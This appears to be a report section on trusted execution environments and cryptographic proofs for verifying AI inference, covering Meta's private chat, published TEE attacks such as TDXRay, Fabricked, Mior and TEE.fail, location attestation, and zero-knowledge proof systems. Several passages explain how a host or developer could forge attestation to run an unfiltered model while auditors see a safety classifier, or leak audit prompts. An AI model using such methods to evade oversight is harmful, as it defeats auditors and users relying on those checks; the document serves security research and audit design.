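Users could provide some of the missing evidence. WhatsApp lets them turn on reports that record their requests, the answers and the attestation details. Someone who received a harmful summary could show the report to a regulator. But the reports are off by default, they omit messages that are no longer available, and a person misusing the service has no reason to share one.

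Investigators would also lose the context that connects separate conversations. An attacker can divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and ask them in different chats or from different accounts. Meta's system processes each request independently and keeps nothing afterwards, so a classifier inside it can check only the conversation that the phone sends. Anonymous credentials let Meta limit each account's usage but not identify which account sent a dangerous request. A system that kept records of users could detect more misuse, but an attacker who broke into it could also learn more about them.

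Meta has chosen to block misuse without reporting it to staff. Its classifiers run inside the TEE, and the system hides the size of the traffic to and from them so that Meta can't infer what they decided. According to Good Morning America, Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that Incognito Chat first tries to steer users towards helpful information, then refuses to answer, and may eventually stop interacting with them. Users also have to confirm their age.

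Running the classifiers out of sight also makes it harder for users to find out what Meta blocks. Cloudflare's log has entries for the thresholds of Meta's safety checks and for a database they use, so outsiders can tell when these change, but the models themselves are private. If Meta, perhaps under government pressure, trained one to refuse questions about a banned political party, its hash would change just as it would after a routine update. Researchers would have to discover the restriction by questioning the chatbot.

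## Software and side-channel attacks on trusted execution environments

Trail of Bits audited the software Meta wrote, but did not review the AMD and NVIDIA firmware underneath it. Other researchers have attacked that layer directly. In the experiments below, the attacker controls the host's software, as a cloud company or an intruder in its systems would, but never touches the machine. An attacker who can wire a device to the memory has further options.

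### Leaked secrets and false attestations

These attacks can expose a machine's memory or falsify its attestation quote. In the earlier example, image A runs a model behind a safety classifier, and the unapproved image B runs the model alone. If the host can read the memory of a machine running A, users lose their privacy and the developer's weights may be stolen. The quote is still accurate, because A and its classifier are running. But if the host can start B and get a quote that reports A, every auditor and user who checks the quote will wrongly believe that the classifier is on.

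Either kind of damage can lead to the other. A key server that accepts the false quote will send B the key to the weights. Anyone who steals the chip's attestation key can sign a quote for any software.

Researchers demonstrated this second route on Intel's SGX in 2018 with an attack called Foreshadow. An enclave's data sits unencrypted in the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor that all programs share. To save time, processors start working with data before they finish checking whether a program may read it. Foreshadow used the traces of this early work to read the enclave's data. The researchers extracted Intel's attestation keys and forged quotes with them.

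Plundervolt, published in 2019, exploited a control that let software lower the processor's voltage. Lowering it slightly caused arithmetic errors inside the enclave, from which the researchers could calculate an encryption key. Intel responded with updates that disabled the voltage control. In both attacks, the memory encryption worked as designed, but the enclave shared a cache and a power supply with the attacker's software.

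### Recovering prompts from Intel TDX

Sharing a cache is still a problem for the newer TEEs that protect whole virtual machines. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) recovered users' prompts from a language model running in Intel TDX without decrypting any memory.

The leak comes from the tokenizer, which looks up each token's number in a table where every token has a fixed place. The host can't read the table, but it manages the virtual machine's memory and shares its caches, so it can work out which places the tokenizer accessed. If the host knows the model's vocabulary, it can translate those places back into text.

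Tokenizing normally happens on the CPU before the GPU receives anything, so confidential computing on the GPU doesn't prevent the leak. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Companies often build private models by retraining public ones, usually keeping the public vocabulary. A secret vocabulary would defeat the attack as published, but Hornetz and colleagues consider such vocabularies rare.

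All three generations of Intel Xeon processors they tested were affected. They ran the full attack on the newest, a Xeon 6736P, against small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights. They first tried to recover 500 one-sentence questions from a public dataset, and then personal details from 500 invented user profiles. The model processed each prompt only once.

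| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles that leaked the US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles that leaked all the credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Similarity is 100% minus the share of characters that someone would have to change to turn the recovered text into the original. The figures assume that the attacker has already found the tokenizer's table in memory. Finding it took about six hours for Llama, but the attacker has to do this only once each time the program starts. After that, tokenizing a question while the attacker monitored the process took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, a delay that a user would hardly notice.

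The test machine had a single processor core and ran a program built for the experiment. A commercial service handles many users' prompts at once, which might make the signal harder to read. But Hornetz and colleagues think the method could extend to the model's answers.

TDXRay leaks secrets but leaves attestation intact, so it mainly threatens users who send prompts to private AI services. It also matters for audits, because an auditor's secret test questions are also prompts. A developer who runs an attested audit on its own servers could use a leak like this to learn the questions and train its next model on them. That model could then get a good score, and the attestation quotes confirming the score would be accurate.

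### Hiding the tokenizer's memory accesses

Software can close this leak. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the tokenizer's table with an oblivious map, a data structure designed to make every lookup produce the same pattern of memory accesses. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds each. At 5 microseconds each, 1,000 lookups would add 5 milliseconds to a request, far less than the model usually needs to write an answer. The researchers expect long prompts to need a more efficient method.

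The map's entries must all be the same size, so smaller entries save memory but exclude long tokens. With 32-byte entries, Llama would lose 3,976 of its 128,256 tokens, but these make up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text. With 8-byte entries, the excluded tokens would make up 10% of the sample. *OTRO* (2026) also treats oblivious memory as the natural defence and tests another way to build it into a tokenizer.

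A program inside the virtual machine could also watch for signs of an attack, such as unusually many page faults or cache misses. Stopping this kind of spying for every program would require changes to Intel's hardware. Without those changes, each developer has to find and fix the leaks in its own software. Hornetz and colleagues told Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the attack in November 2025.

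### Forging attestation reports on AMD processors

Several recent attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP do more damage because they let the host change a protected machine and falsify its attestation report. Most exploit the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. The security processor that signs attestation reports must use this network to reach main memory. Because motherboards differ, AMD lets the motherboard's start-up firmware configure part of the network, even though AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted.

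*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious firmware could misdirect the security processor's messages. When SEV-SNP starts, the security processor fills in the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The attack prevents some of these entries from reaching memory, but the security processor still reports a successful start. The host can then override the protections the table was supposed to enforce.

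The researchers used this to switch on debug mode in a protected virtual machine, which let the host read and change the machine's memory, and to make a malicious image produce the attestation report of a trusted one. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and that the host could turn on debug mode after the machine had passed attestation. A host could therefore pass attestation with an approved image and then alter it.

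*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) achieved the same results in a different way, with control of only the hypervisor. A hypervisor setting made the security processor ignore the main processor's caches. The security processor then worked with outdated copies of data, and the main processor could overwrite what the security processor had written. This let the host forge the record that holds a virtual machine's measurement and debug setting. The attack succeeded every time on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor, the two latest AMD generations tested.

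ETH Zurich researchers published a related attack, Mior, in November 2026. It sends the security processor's messages to a device such as a graphics card, which returns the values the security processor expects. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack on a protected machine's memory succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the researchers copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one. They ran Mior on one Zen 5 processor and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable.

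Skyfall, published in the same week by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, only leaks secrets. It reads data that a protected machine has left in the processor's cache, and it recovered the key to an encrypted disk.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Leaks secrets | Falsifies attestation | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Yes | Yes | Firmware fixes from December 2025 |
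| Staleus | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Accepted the flaw as within its threat model and issued an advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and an attached device | Yes | Yes | Security firmware dated August 2026, with an update for server makers planned for December |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Yes | No | Processor update dated August 2026, with an update for server makers planned for November |

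All three forgery attacks work without a stolen attestation key. The attacker makes the security processor hold false information about a virtual machine, and the processor then signs the false report itself. The firmware version in the report should therefore still be correct, so a verifier can reject machines that lack the fix. AMD's bulletin on Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, lists the versions that verifiers should require and rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. This score counts damage to integrity but none to confidentiality, although debug mode lets the host read the protected memory.

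### Whether a host could steal a model's weights

In 2024, an experiment called HyperTheft recovered the weights of neural networks running inside a TEE by observing changes in the encrypted memory. If the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, a host that can read the ciphertext can tell when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. The networks were far smaller than a leading language model.

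Some TEEs can keep the host from reading even the ciphertext. TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read protected memory, and AMD offers an optional feature called ciphertext hiding. The Mior attack worked even with ciphertext hiding turned on.

Side channels are usually too slow to copy a large model directly. A channel that leaks 50 bits a second would take about 5,000 years to copy a terabyte of weights, but only about five seconds to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Under the key-release designs described earlier, the encrypted weights sit in ordinary cloud storage and the key passes through the protected machine. A host that learns the key can decrypt all the weights without attacking the TEE again.

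Skyfall shows that this shortcut is realistic by recovering a disk key. But to make the test easier, the researchers changed the victim's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the processor's registers. According to the paper, the host in a real attack could step through the program until it reached the same point.

Fabricked, Staleus and Mior also let the host read the protected machine's memory directly. The weights pass through that memory on their way to the GPU, so the host could try to copy them or find the key there. It could also get the key by starting an unapproved image with a false quote.

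### How far the GPU is exposed

An attack on the CPU can also defeat the GPU's protection. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, examined NVIDIA's H100 and pointed out that anyone who compromises the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's security, because that machine configures the GPU. Their test server paired eight H100s with AMD Zen 4 processors, on which Staleus works.

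A host that can falsify the virtual machine's measurement can also replace the software in it that checks the GPU, and misreport the result. A verifier could ask for the GPU's own signed report, but this covers the GPU's identity, firmware and security settings, so it wouldn't reveal that someone had removed the safety classifier.

The connection between the CPU and the GPU is a second possible target. Earlier researchers reconstructed models from unencrypted traffic on such connections. The H100 encrypts this traffic, which makes the attack harder. The third target is the GPU itself. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the analysis, explains that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory while it is in use. It relies on a firewall to keep the host out of a protected region, which can cover about 90% of the memory. The GPU also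 has to erase its memory before another virtual machine can use it.

Researchers have found ways for one program to get information about another that shares the same NVIDIA GPU, including through the GPU's caches. These attacks usually need direct access to the GPU from inside the victim's protected environment. A host that had already broken into the virtual machine would have that access.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They could not determine which of the GPU's internal processors signs the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents. Which one signs doesn't affect security, since users have to trust both, but the uncertainty shows how little outsiders can inspect.

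Published attacks are a poor guide to which vendor's hardware is safest. Schlüter and colleagues originally wanted to study Intel's internal network too, but Intel's checks were proprietary and undocumented, so they concentrated on AMD, which had published documentation and some of its source code. AMD's openness made its flaws easier to find and report, while similar flaws in Intel or NVIDIA hardware could go unnoticed for longer.

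### What vendors accept, and whether patches are enough

Vendors treat side channels differently from flaws like Fabricked. Intel excludes attacks through shared processor resources from TDX's threat model. In its announcement *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following its guidance on side channels. Hornetz and colleagues' oblivious map supports that claim for one tokenizer. But this leaves developers responsible for preventing leaks, and a selling point of confidential virtual machines is that they run existing programs unchanged.

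The PowerHooK attack extracts parts of encryption keys by having software measure the processor's power use. AMD similarly considers it another way to exploit known weaknesses. It says the attack needs access to the processor's built-in power meter, and that SEV-SNP offers a supported configuration to address this.

Defenders of these environments can reply that most published flaws have fixes, and that researchers usually report flaws before any known attacks use them. Companies also look for flaws. Google, for example, published a security review of TDX 1.5. It cites an earlier review by Microsoft and Intel that found several vulnerabilities in the TDX firmware.

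Fixes have not always lasted. Intel changed TDX to stop hosts from running a protected machine one instruction at a time (single-stepping), which makes many side channels easier to exploit. *TDXploit* found a flaw in that defence and single-stepped the machine with more than 99.99% accuracy, better than without the defence. *SKYFALL* also exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for leaks disclosed in 2025. *RMPocalypse* (2025) broke SEV-SNP on all three generations that support it, and Fabricked, Staleus and Mior followed within about a year. These three later attacks had different causes, so fixing one did not prevent the next.

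A patch also can't recover stolen weights or restore the value of old quotes as evidence. If the machines that signed a log of safety tests in 2025 were vulnerable to Fabricked, an auditor can't use the log to prove that those tests took place as described. The auditor could repeat the tests on patched machines if the developer still had the models, but couldn't check which software had answered users that year.

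AI tools could help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but these experiments provide little evidence about which side would gain more. Hornetz and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to pick out the prompts from the text fragments their attack had already recovered. Schlüter and colleagues studied the firmware using automated pattern matching and manual analysis. Neither group reported an AI system discovering a flaw in a TEE.

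If AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities, the delay before machines are patched will matter more. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, its first fixes are dated December, and the researchers went public in April 2026. AI could help engineers write a fix, but AMD still has to release it, server makers have to include it in their updates, and operators have to install it. A malicious operator has no reason to install it, so the verifier has to refuse quotes from unpatched machines and may have to go without the service until the update arrives.

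## Physical attacks on server memory and the forging of attestations

AMD released firmware fixes for the software attacks on its attestation, and a verifier can require them. Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, have no such fix. To carry them out, someone has to open the server and fit a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. The company that owns the server can do this, unlike an intruder on the network.

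### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

A device on the wires between the processor and the memory can read only ciphertext, but HyperTheft showed that this can be enough for an attack. The same value encrypts differently at different addresses, but if a program writes it to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption, and *TEE Anchor* identifies it as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

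Suppose a program signs messages with the secret number 01110110. It works through the number two bits at a time and stores each pair at the same address. The ciphertexts below are invented.

| Write | Secret bits | Ciphertext, deterministic | Ciphertext, with a counter mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 11 | 62 | 90 |
| 3 | 01 | 17 | 41 |
| 4 | 10 | 49 | 55 |

With deterministic encryption, an attacker can see that the first and third pairs are equal and that the other two differ from them and from each other. This cuts the possible secrets from 256 to 24. If the attacker has also seen the program write known values to that address, they can use those ciphertexts (01 encrypts to 17, 10 to 49 and 11 to 62) to read the whole secret. Mixing in a counter that changes with every write hides the repetition.

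Early SGX, on processors for personal computers, varied the encryption with every write and detected when someone had altered or replayed memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that server chips lost these protections as the amount of memory they could encrypt grew from 512 MB to 1 TB. AI needs the larger amount, since even a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB in the usual 16-bit format.

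Without a replay check, the processor will decrypt old ciphertext that an attacker has put back in memory and treat it as current. The attacker can put it back by creating an alias, a second address for the same memory cell. The host then writes to an address it is allowed to use, and the data lands in a cell that belongs to a protected machine.

### What each attack needed and obtained

The 2024 BadRAM attack used memory aliases to break SEV-SNP's attestation. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) put its total cost at about $10. The attacker needs access to the memory module only once, so a supplier could tamper with it before delivery. AMD responded with a check for aliases, which Intel's server TEEs also have. Battering RAM, an attack from the same team, evades checks made at start-up.

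| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4, the older standard | DDR4 | DDR5, the current standard |
| Equipment | Second-hand electronics | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Records ciphertext | Creates aliases | Records ciphertext |
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | An attestation key | Secrets from protected memory | Intel attestation keys, and other keys from Intel and AMD machines |

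The Battering RAM price comes from SecurityWeek, and KU Leuven, the team's university, gives a similar figure of less than 50 euros. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap took up to 45 minutes to extract a key. The prices don't include the researchers' time or expertise. Still, Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment of this kind, and companies whose products rely on TEEs had argued that such attacks were practical only in a well-equipped laboratory.

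### How TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's attestation without a TEE

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended the WireTap attack to current servers, testing fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. The attacker needs control of the operating system and a device attached to the server's memory.

On an Intel server, the quoting enclave signs quotes with an attestation key. A second Intel enclave certifies that key with the provisioning certification key, which is specific to the chip and has a certificate from Intel. SGX and TDX both depend on this arrangement. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of ciphertexts like the one in the example and used it to recover the chip's certification key from a single signing operation. They then created their own attestation key and certified it with the recovered key, which let them sign a quote for any software on any computer. The machines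 they attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier that required the latest patches would have accepted the forged quotes.

The researchers tried the forgeries on dstack, software from the Phala Network that runs applications in TDX and can also show users an attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. They didn't have to break the GPU, because its report shows only that a real GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. Software in the CVM is supposed to link that GPU to the machine the user is connected to, and the forged TDX quote made it appear that this software was running when it wasn't. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE.

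An AI company could deceive an auditor in the same way, by running the unfiltered image B while presenting quotes for image A and for a real GPU.

Protecting attestation keys wouldn't stop all of these attacks. Secret, a blockchain network that hides its users' data, shares one master key among all its machines. Without attacking Intel's attestation enclaves, Chuang and colleagues used the memory device to take a private key directly from one machine's enclave, then used it to obtain the master key. A customer who hosts a model on its own machines might be able to extract the key that decrypts the weights in a similar way.

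The researchers extracted signing keys from a program in a CVM on AMD's Zen 5. The processor had ciphertext hiding turned on, but that feature doesn't protect against a device attached to the memory bus. The researchers didn't report extracting AMD's attestation key. Intel's attestation key is easier to reach this way because SGX and TDX hold it in main memory, as *TEE Anchor* notes.

### When physical attacks can be left out of scope

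Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 among the affected platforms and says that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against. That accurately describes what many buyers want, but AMD's technical documents exclude this threat. Intel's are less clear about whether they exclude attacks like TEE.fail, which works by capturing memory contents. Intel says in a white paper that TDX strengthens the defence against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory, including capturing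 its contents, but not against replay.

The exclusion is tolerable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. Flashbots, which develops trading infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain and runs services on TDX, explains in *Mind the Gap* that such a customer has a contract with the provider, trusts its security staff and can take it to court. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) add in *Proof of Cloud* that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

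None of this helps a verifier trying to check the operator, who may be an AI developer, a customer hosting someone else's model, or a state that has signed a treaty limiting its AI. Blockchain networks faced this problem early because many let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is located. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator in BuilderNet, a system for assembling Ethereum blocks, could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without being detected.

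Guarding a data center also protects only the machines inside it. Suppose a developer keeps its models in a guarded cloud data center, and its key server accepts any valid quote for image A. A thief could buy a server of the same type, extract its certification key at home, and send the key server a forged quote. The key server would release the key to the weights, even though the thief never entered the data center. To prevent this, the key server has to check that the quote came from a machine in the guarded data center.

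### Whether one stolen key discredits the whole system

With a stolen Intel certification key, an attacker can forge any measurement, setting or random number in a quote. But Intel's certificate ties the key to one processor's identifier, so every forgery appears to come from the chip whose key was stolen. Once Intel learns of the theft, it can revoke that certificate. The keys of other chips remain secure.

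Losing the vendor's own signing key would do the most damage, but two other kinds of secret are also worse to lose than one chip's key:

- *A seed for many keys.* Researchers extracted one from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes. Someone with the seed can calculate the chip's new attestation key after every firmware update, so the verifier has to reject that chip permanently.
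- *A key that many chips share.* In March 2026 a researcher reported extracting a "global wrapping key" from an Intel Gemini Lake processor, an older and cheaper line. It decrypts each device's own SGX key. Intel (2026) says that the issue affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, that the researcher's machines lacked important protections, and that TDX is unaffected. A verifier worried about a shared key would have to distrust the whole product line.

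A single stolen chip key doesn't discredit the whole system, because the key can be revoked. But revocation depends on someone noticing the theft, and the forged quotes look normal. The clearest warning signs would be one chip's identifier appearing in two places at once, or an identifier missing from the provider's list. To detect these, a verifier has to record identifiers or compare them with the list. When a theft is discovered, its date may be unknown, which casts doubt on every earlier quote from that chip.

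An auditor is in a worse position than a cloud customer. A developer that extracts a key from one of its own listed servers can keep that server in the building, so the server's identifier raises no suspicion. The auditor also has no reason to think that the developer would extract keys from only one server.

The auditor can at least make cheating laborious by demanding a quote from every chip on the list. According to a press report that Schneier cites, the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. At that rate, attacking 10,000 servers would take 500 hours, plus the time to open each machine and fit the device. The job would probably involve many employees, any of whom might disclose it. But a developer that wants to hide a single unrestricted model may need to forge quotes for only a few servers.

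### Proving which data centre a machine is in

A normal quote gives no evidence of the machine's location. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses the term "Proof of Cloud" for cryptographic proof that the hardware is in a facility run by an identifiable provider. The verifier still has to trust the provider, but the proof is meant to identify which provider that is.

Google already offers a simple version for TDX, which works only for its own cloud. The verifier takes the chip's identifier from the certificate in the quote and looks it up in a public registry of Google's machines. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* gives customers instructions for the check, and Flashbots has added the check to its verification software.

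Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. When a provider sells an old server, a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer matches.

*TEE Anchor* uses much the same idea on Intel, AMD and Arm chips. An organisation issues a certificate for each chip's permanent identifier, and the verifier compares it with the identifier in the quote. The certificate doesn't cover the attestation key because that key changes with every firmware update. Someone who steals an attestation key can copy the organisation's public certificates, but the forged quote will still contain the wrong chip's identifier. The organisation can also revoke a certificate itself, which may be faster than waiting for the chip vendor. In tests on TDX, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The Arm version ran only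 on an emulator because no production chips were available.

Flashbots' own protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance, combines the CVM's quote with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. It is meant to stop an operator from running the CVM in a basement while fetching the TPM's responses from a genuine cloud server. The CVM includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its quote, and the verifier checks that the software measurements in the two quotes match. If the tenant controls the host software, the TPM's key also works only when the host has started approved software. This gives the verifier evidence about the hypervisor, which Intel's scheme doesn't provide.

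Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that the protocol resists such relaying, assuming that nobody tampers with the provider's hardware. *TEE Anchor* criticises the protocol's latency, since a quote takes about 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one. The prototype runs on TDX and uses runtime measurement registers that AMD's SEV-SNP lacks.

All these schemes rely on the provider's own records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest provider could take an endorsed machine out of the building, and the machine would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. An AI developer that endorses its own servers gives an auditor almost no new information, because the developer can physically attack those servers without moving them. *TEE Anchor* excludes this case by assuming that attackers can't physically reach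 the organisation's machines.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of mostly blockchain organisations, relies less on the operator's word. It keeps a public registry that links chip identifiers to facilities, and zkVerify (2025), a member, says that several members check and sign every entry. *TEE Anchor* reports that the evidence can include a visit by members or a tamper-evident radio beacon, and describes the process as expensive. An AI auditor would probably need something similar, along with a way to tell whether anyone had opened the server after the visit. One proposal is to put AI chips in tamper-evident enclosures.

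### What better memory encryption would cost

Location checks do not fix the weakness in the hardware. Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, so fixing the weakness requires new chips. Those chips would have to store or derive a value that changes with every write, and detect old data, without slowing down a terabyte of memory too much. De Meulemeester and Wilke say that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned such strong cryptography. They list closely integrating memory with the processor as an alternative, which would expose fewer wires but limit a server's memory capacity and make the memory harder to change.

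Programmers can hide some repetition themselves. The TEE.fail researchers suggest putting a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data before the processor encrypts them, according to a press report quoted in the comments under Schneier's post. This doubles the memory the data needs, so a terabyte of weights would take up two terabytes. Protecting only the cryptographic keys would need far less extra memory, at 64 bytes for a 256-bit key instead of 32, and would cover the secrets that TEE.fail targeted. But developers would have to find every place where a program handles a key, including in Intel's own enclaves, which only Intel can change. The counters alone also wouldn't stop an attacker from putting old ciphertext back.

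## Measured costs of hardware trust, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation

Cryptography can check or protect an AI computation without trusting a chip vendor or whoever has physical access to the chip. Recomputation, which simply repeats some of the work, also avoids that trust. These methods guarantee different things:

- A zero-knowledge proof shows that output y came from input x under weights W to which the provider has committed, without revealing W. The provider still sees x.
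- Secure multiparty computation (MPC) splits secret inputs among several computers, so that no single computer learns them. In its basic form, it doesn't show that the computers followed the agreed procedure.
- Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. The user's data stay secret, but the user can't tell whether the computer ran the right model.
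- Recomputation means running a sample of past requests again and comparing the answers. The checker needs the weights and the prompts.

An attestation quote covers a whole program, including any safety classifier in it, but only if the hardware is sound.

### How to prove what a neural network computed

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI models normally use floating-point numbers, which the GPU rounds after each operation. The rounded result can change with the order of the additions or the number of requests in a batch. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, therefore defines an integer version of a language model in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result. A proof for such a model takes five steps:

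1. The provider commits to the weights by arranging them in a tree of hashes and publishing the top of the tree. Changing any weight would change the published value.
2. The provider runs the model and commits to all the intermediate results in the same way.
3. The proof system expresses each layer as equations. Multiplying by a weight matrix, for example, becomes a set of sums of products.
4. Nonlinear functions, such as exponentials, become lookups in a fixed table. The provider shows that every pair of input and output it used appears in the table.
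5. The verifier checks the equations at a few random points.

Many systems use sumcheck for the last step, which lets a verifier check a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the provider claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. The four terms are the values of g(a, b) = 3 + 2a − b + 3ab when a and b are each 0 or 1.

The provider adds g(a, 0) and g(a, 1) to get s(a) = 5 + 7a, and sends this formula to the verifier. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 5 + 12 = 17, picks a random number for a, say 4, and calculates s(4) = 33. The provider then sends g(4, b) = 11 + 11b. The verifier checks that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 11 + 22 = 33, picks b = 3, and gets 44. Finally, it uses the commitment to check that g(4, 3) is 44.

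A provider who claimed 18 would have to send a false formula for s. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at the verifier's random point. The provider would then have to keep lying until the final check. Sable picks its random points from about 2^124 possibilities. A sum of a billion terms needs about 30 rounds. In practice, the provider derives the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

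Sable computes modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion, so large numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 5 equals 1. A dishonest provider could exploit such false equalities, so Sable also proves that the numbers stay small enough not to wrap around. The lookup check has a similar weakness, because p copies of a false entry would count as zero. A 16,384-token proof makes 720 billion lookups, so Sable splits them into groups smaller than p.

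### What the integer version changes

The integer version of a model differs slightly from the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Solberg found that the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6%.

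These losses are small on average, but they could hide a larger change in how the model responds to dangerous requests. An auditor should therefore test the integer version itself, and the provider has to serve that version for the proofs to apply to users' answers.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to avoid this by proving that ordinary floating-point results fall within an allowed rounding error. It checks only a random sample of the computation, so at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof.

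### What proofs cost in 2026

ZkAudit, published in 2024, used zero-knowledge proofs to audit image classifiers and recommender systems. Applying such proofs to language models was much harder. According to Song, the ZKML system took about an hour on 128 virtual processors to prove one run of an 81-million-weight version of GPT-2. zkLLM, also from 2024, proved a run of a 13-billion-weight Llama model in 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100.

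Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve in November 2026, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and other organisations. FlashProve can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. Solberg published Sable the same month. The table compares FlashProve and Sable with zkLLM on a smaller model, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and with a sampled proof from Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026).

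| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | The next token after each of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.8 MB per text | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Every generated token in a 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | No |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 segments of one run | 1,259 s | 4.34 MiB | No |

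Checking a proof takes much less time than generating one. Checking took 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, 19 seconds for Sable on one processor core, and 46 seconds for the Llama-2-70B proof. None of these checks requires the model's weights.

Proving has become much faster but still takes far longer than running the model. FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM per token and per weight used, although some of the gain comes from a newer GPU. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time needed to read the prompt on an efficient server. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own program for running the integer model, and about 90 times as long as a faster 8-bit program. FlashProve and Sable therefore have about the same overhead relative to efficient inference. At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

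The systems offer different protection. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, so it would suit a multiple-choice test. At its measured speed, 500 such questions would take about 78 minutes on one H100. FlashProve can also check a whole stored reply, but Solberg notes that it uses a looser rule for this and that a reply cut short would pass as a shorter reply. Sable checks every generated token, any random choices and where the reply stops.

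But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. A developer who wants to show users which model they are getting while keeping its weights secret needs a system that hides them, such as FlashProve.

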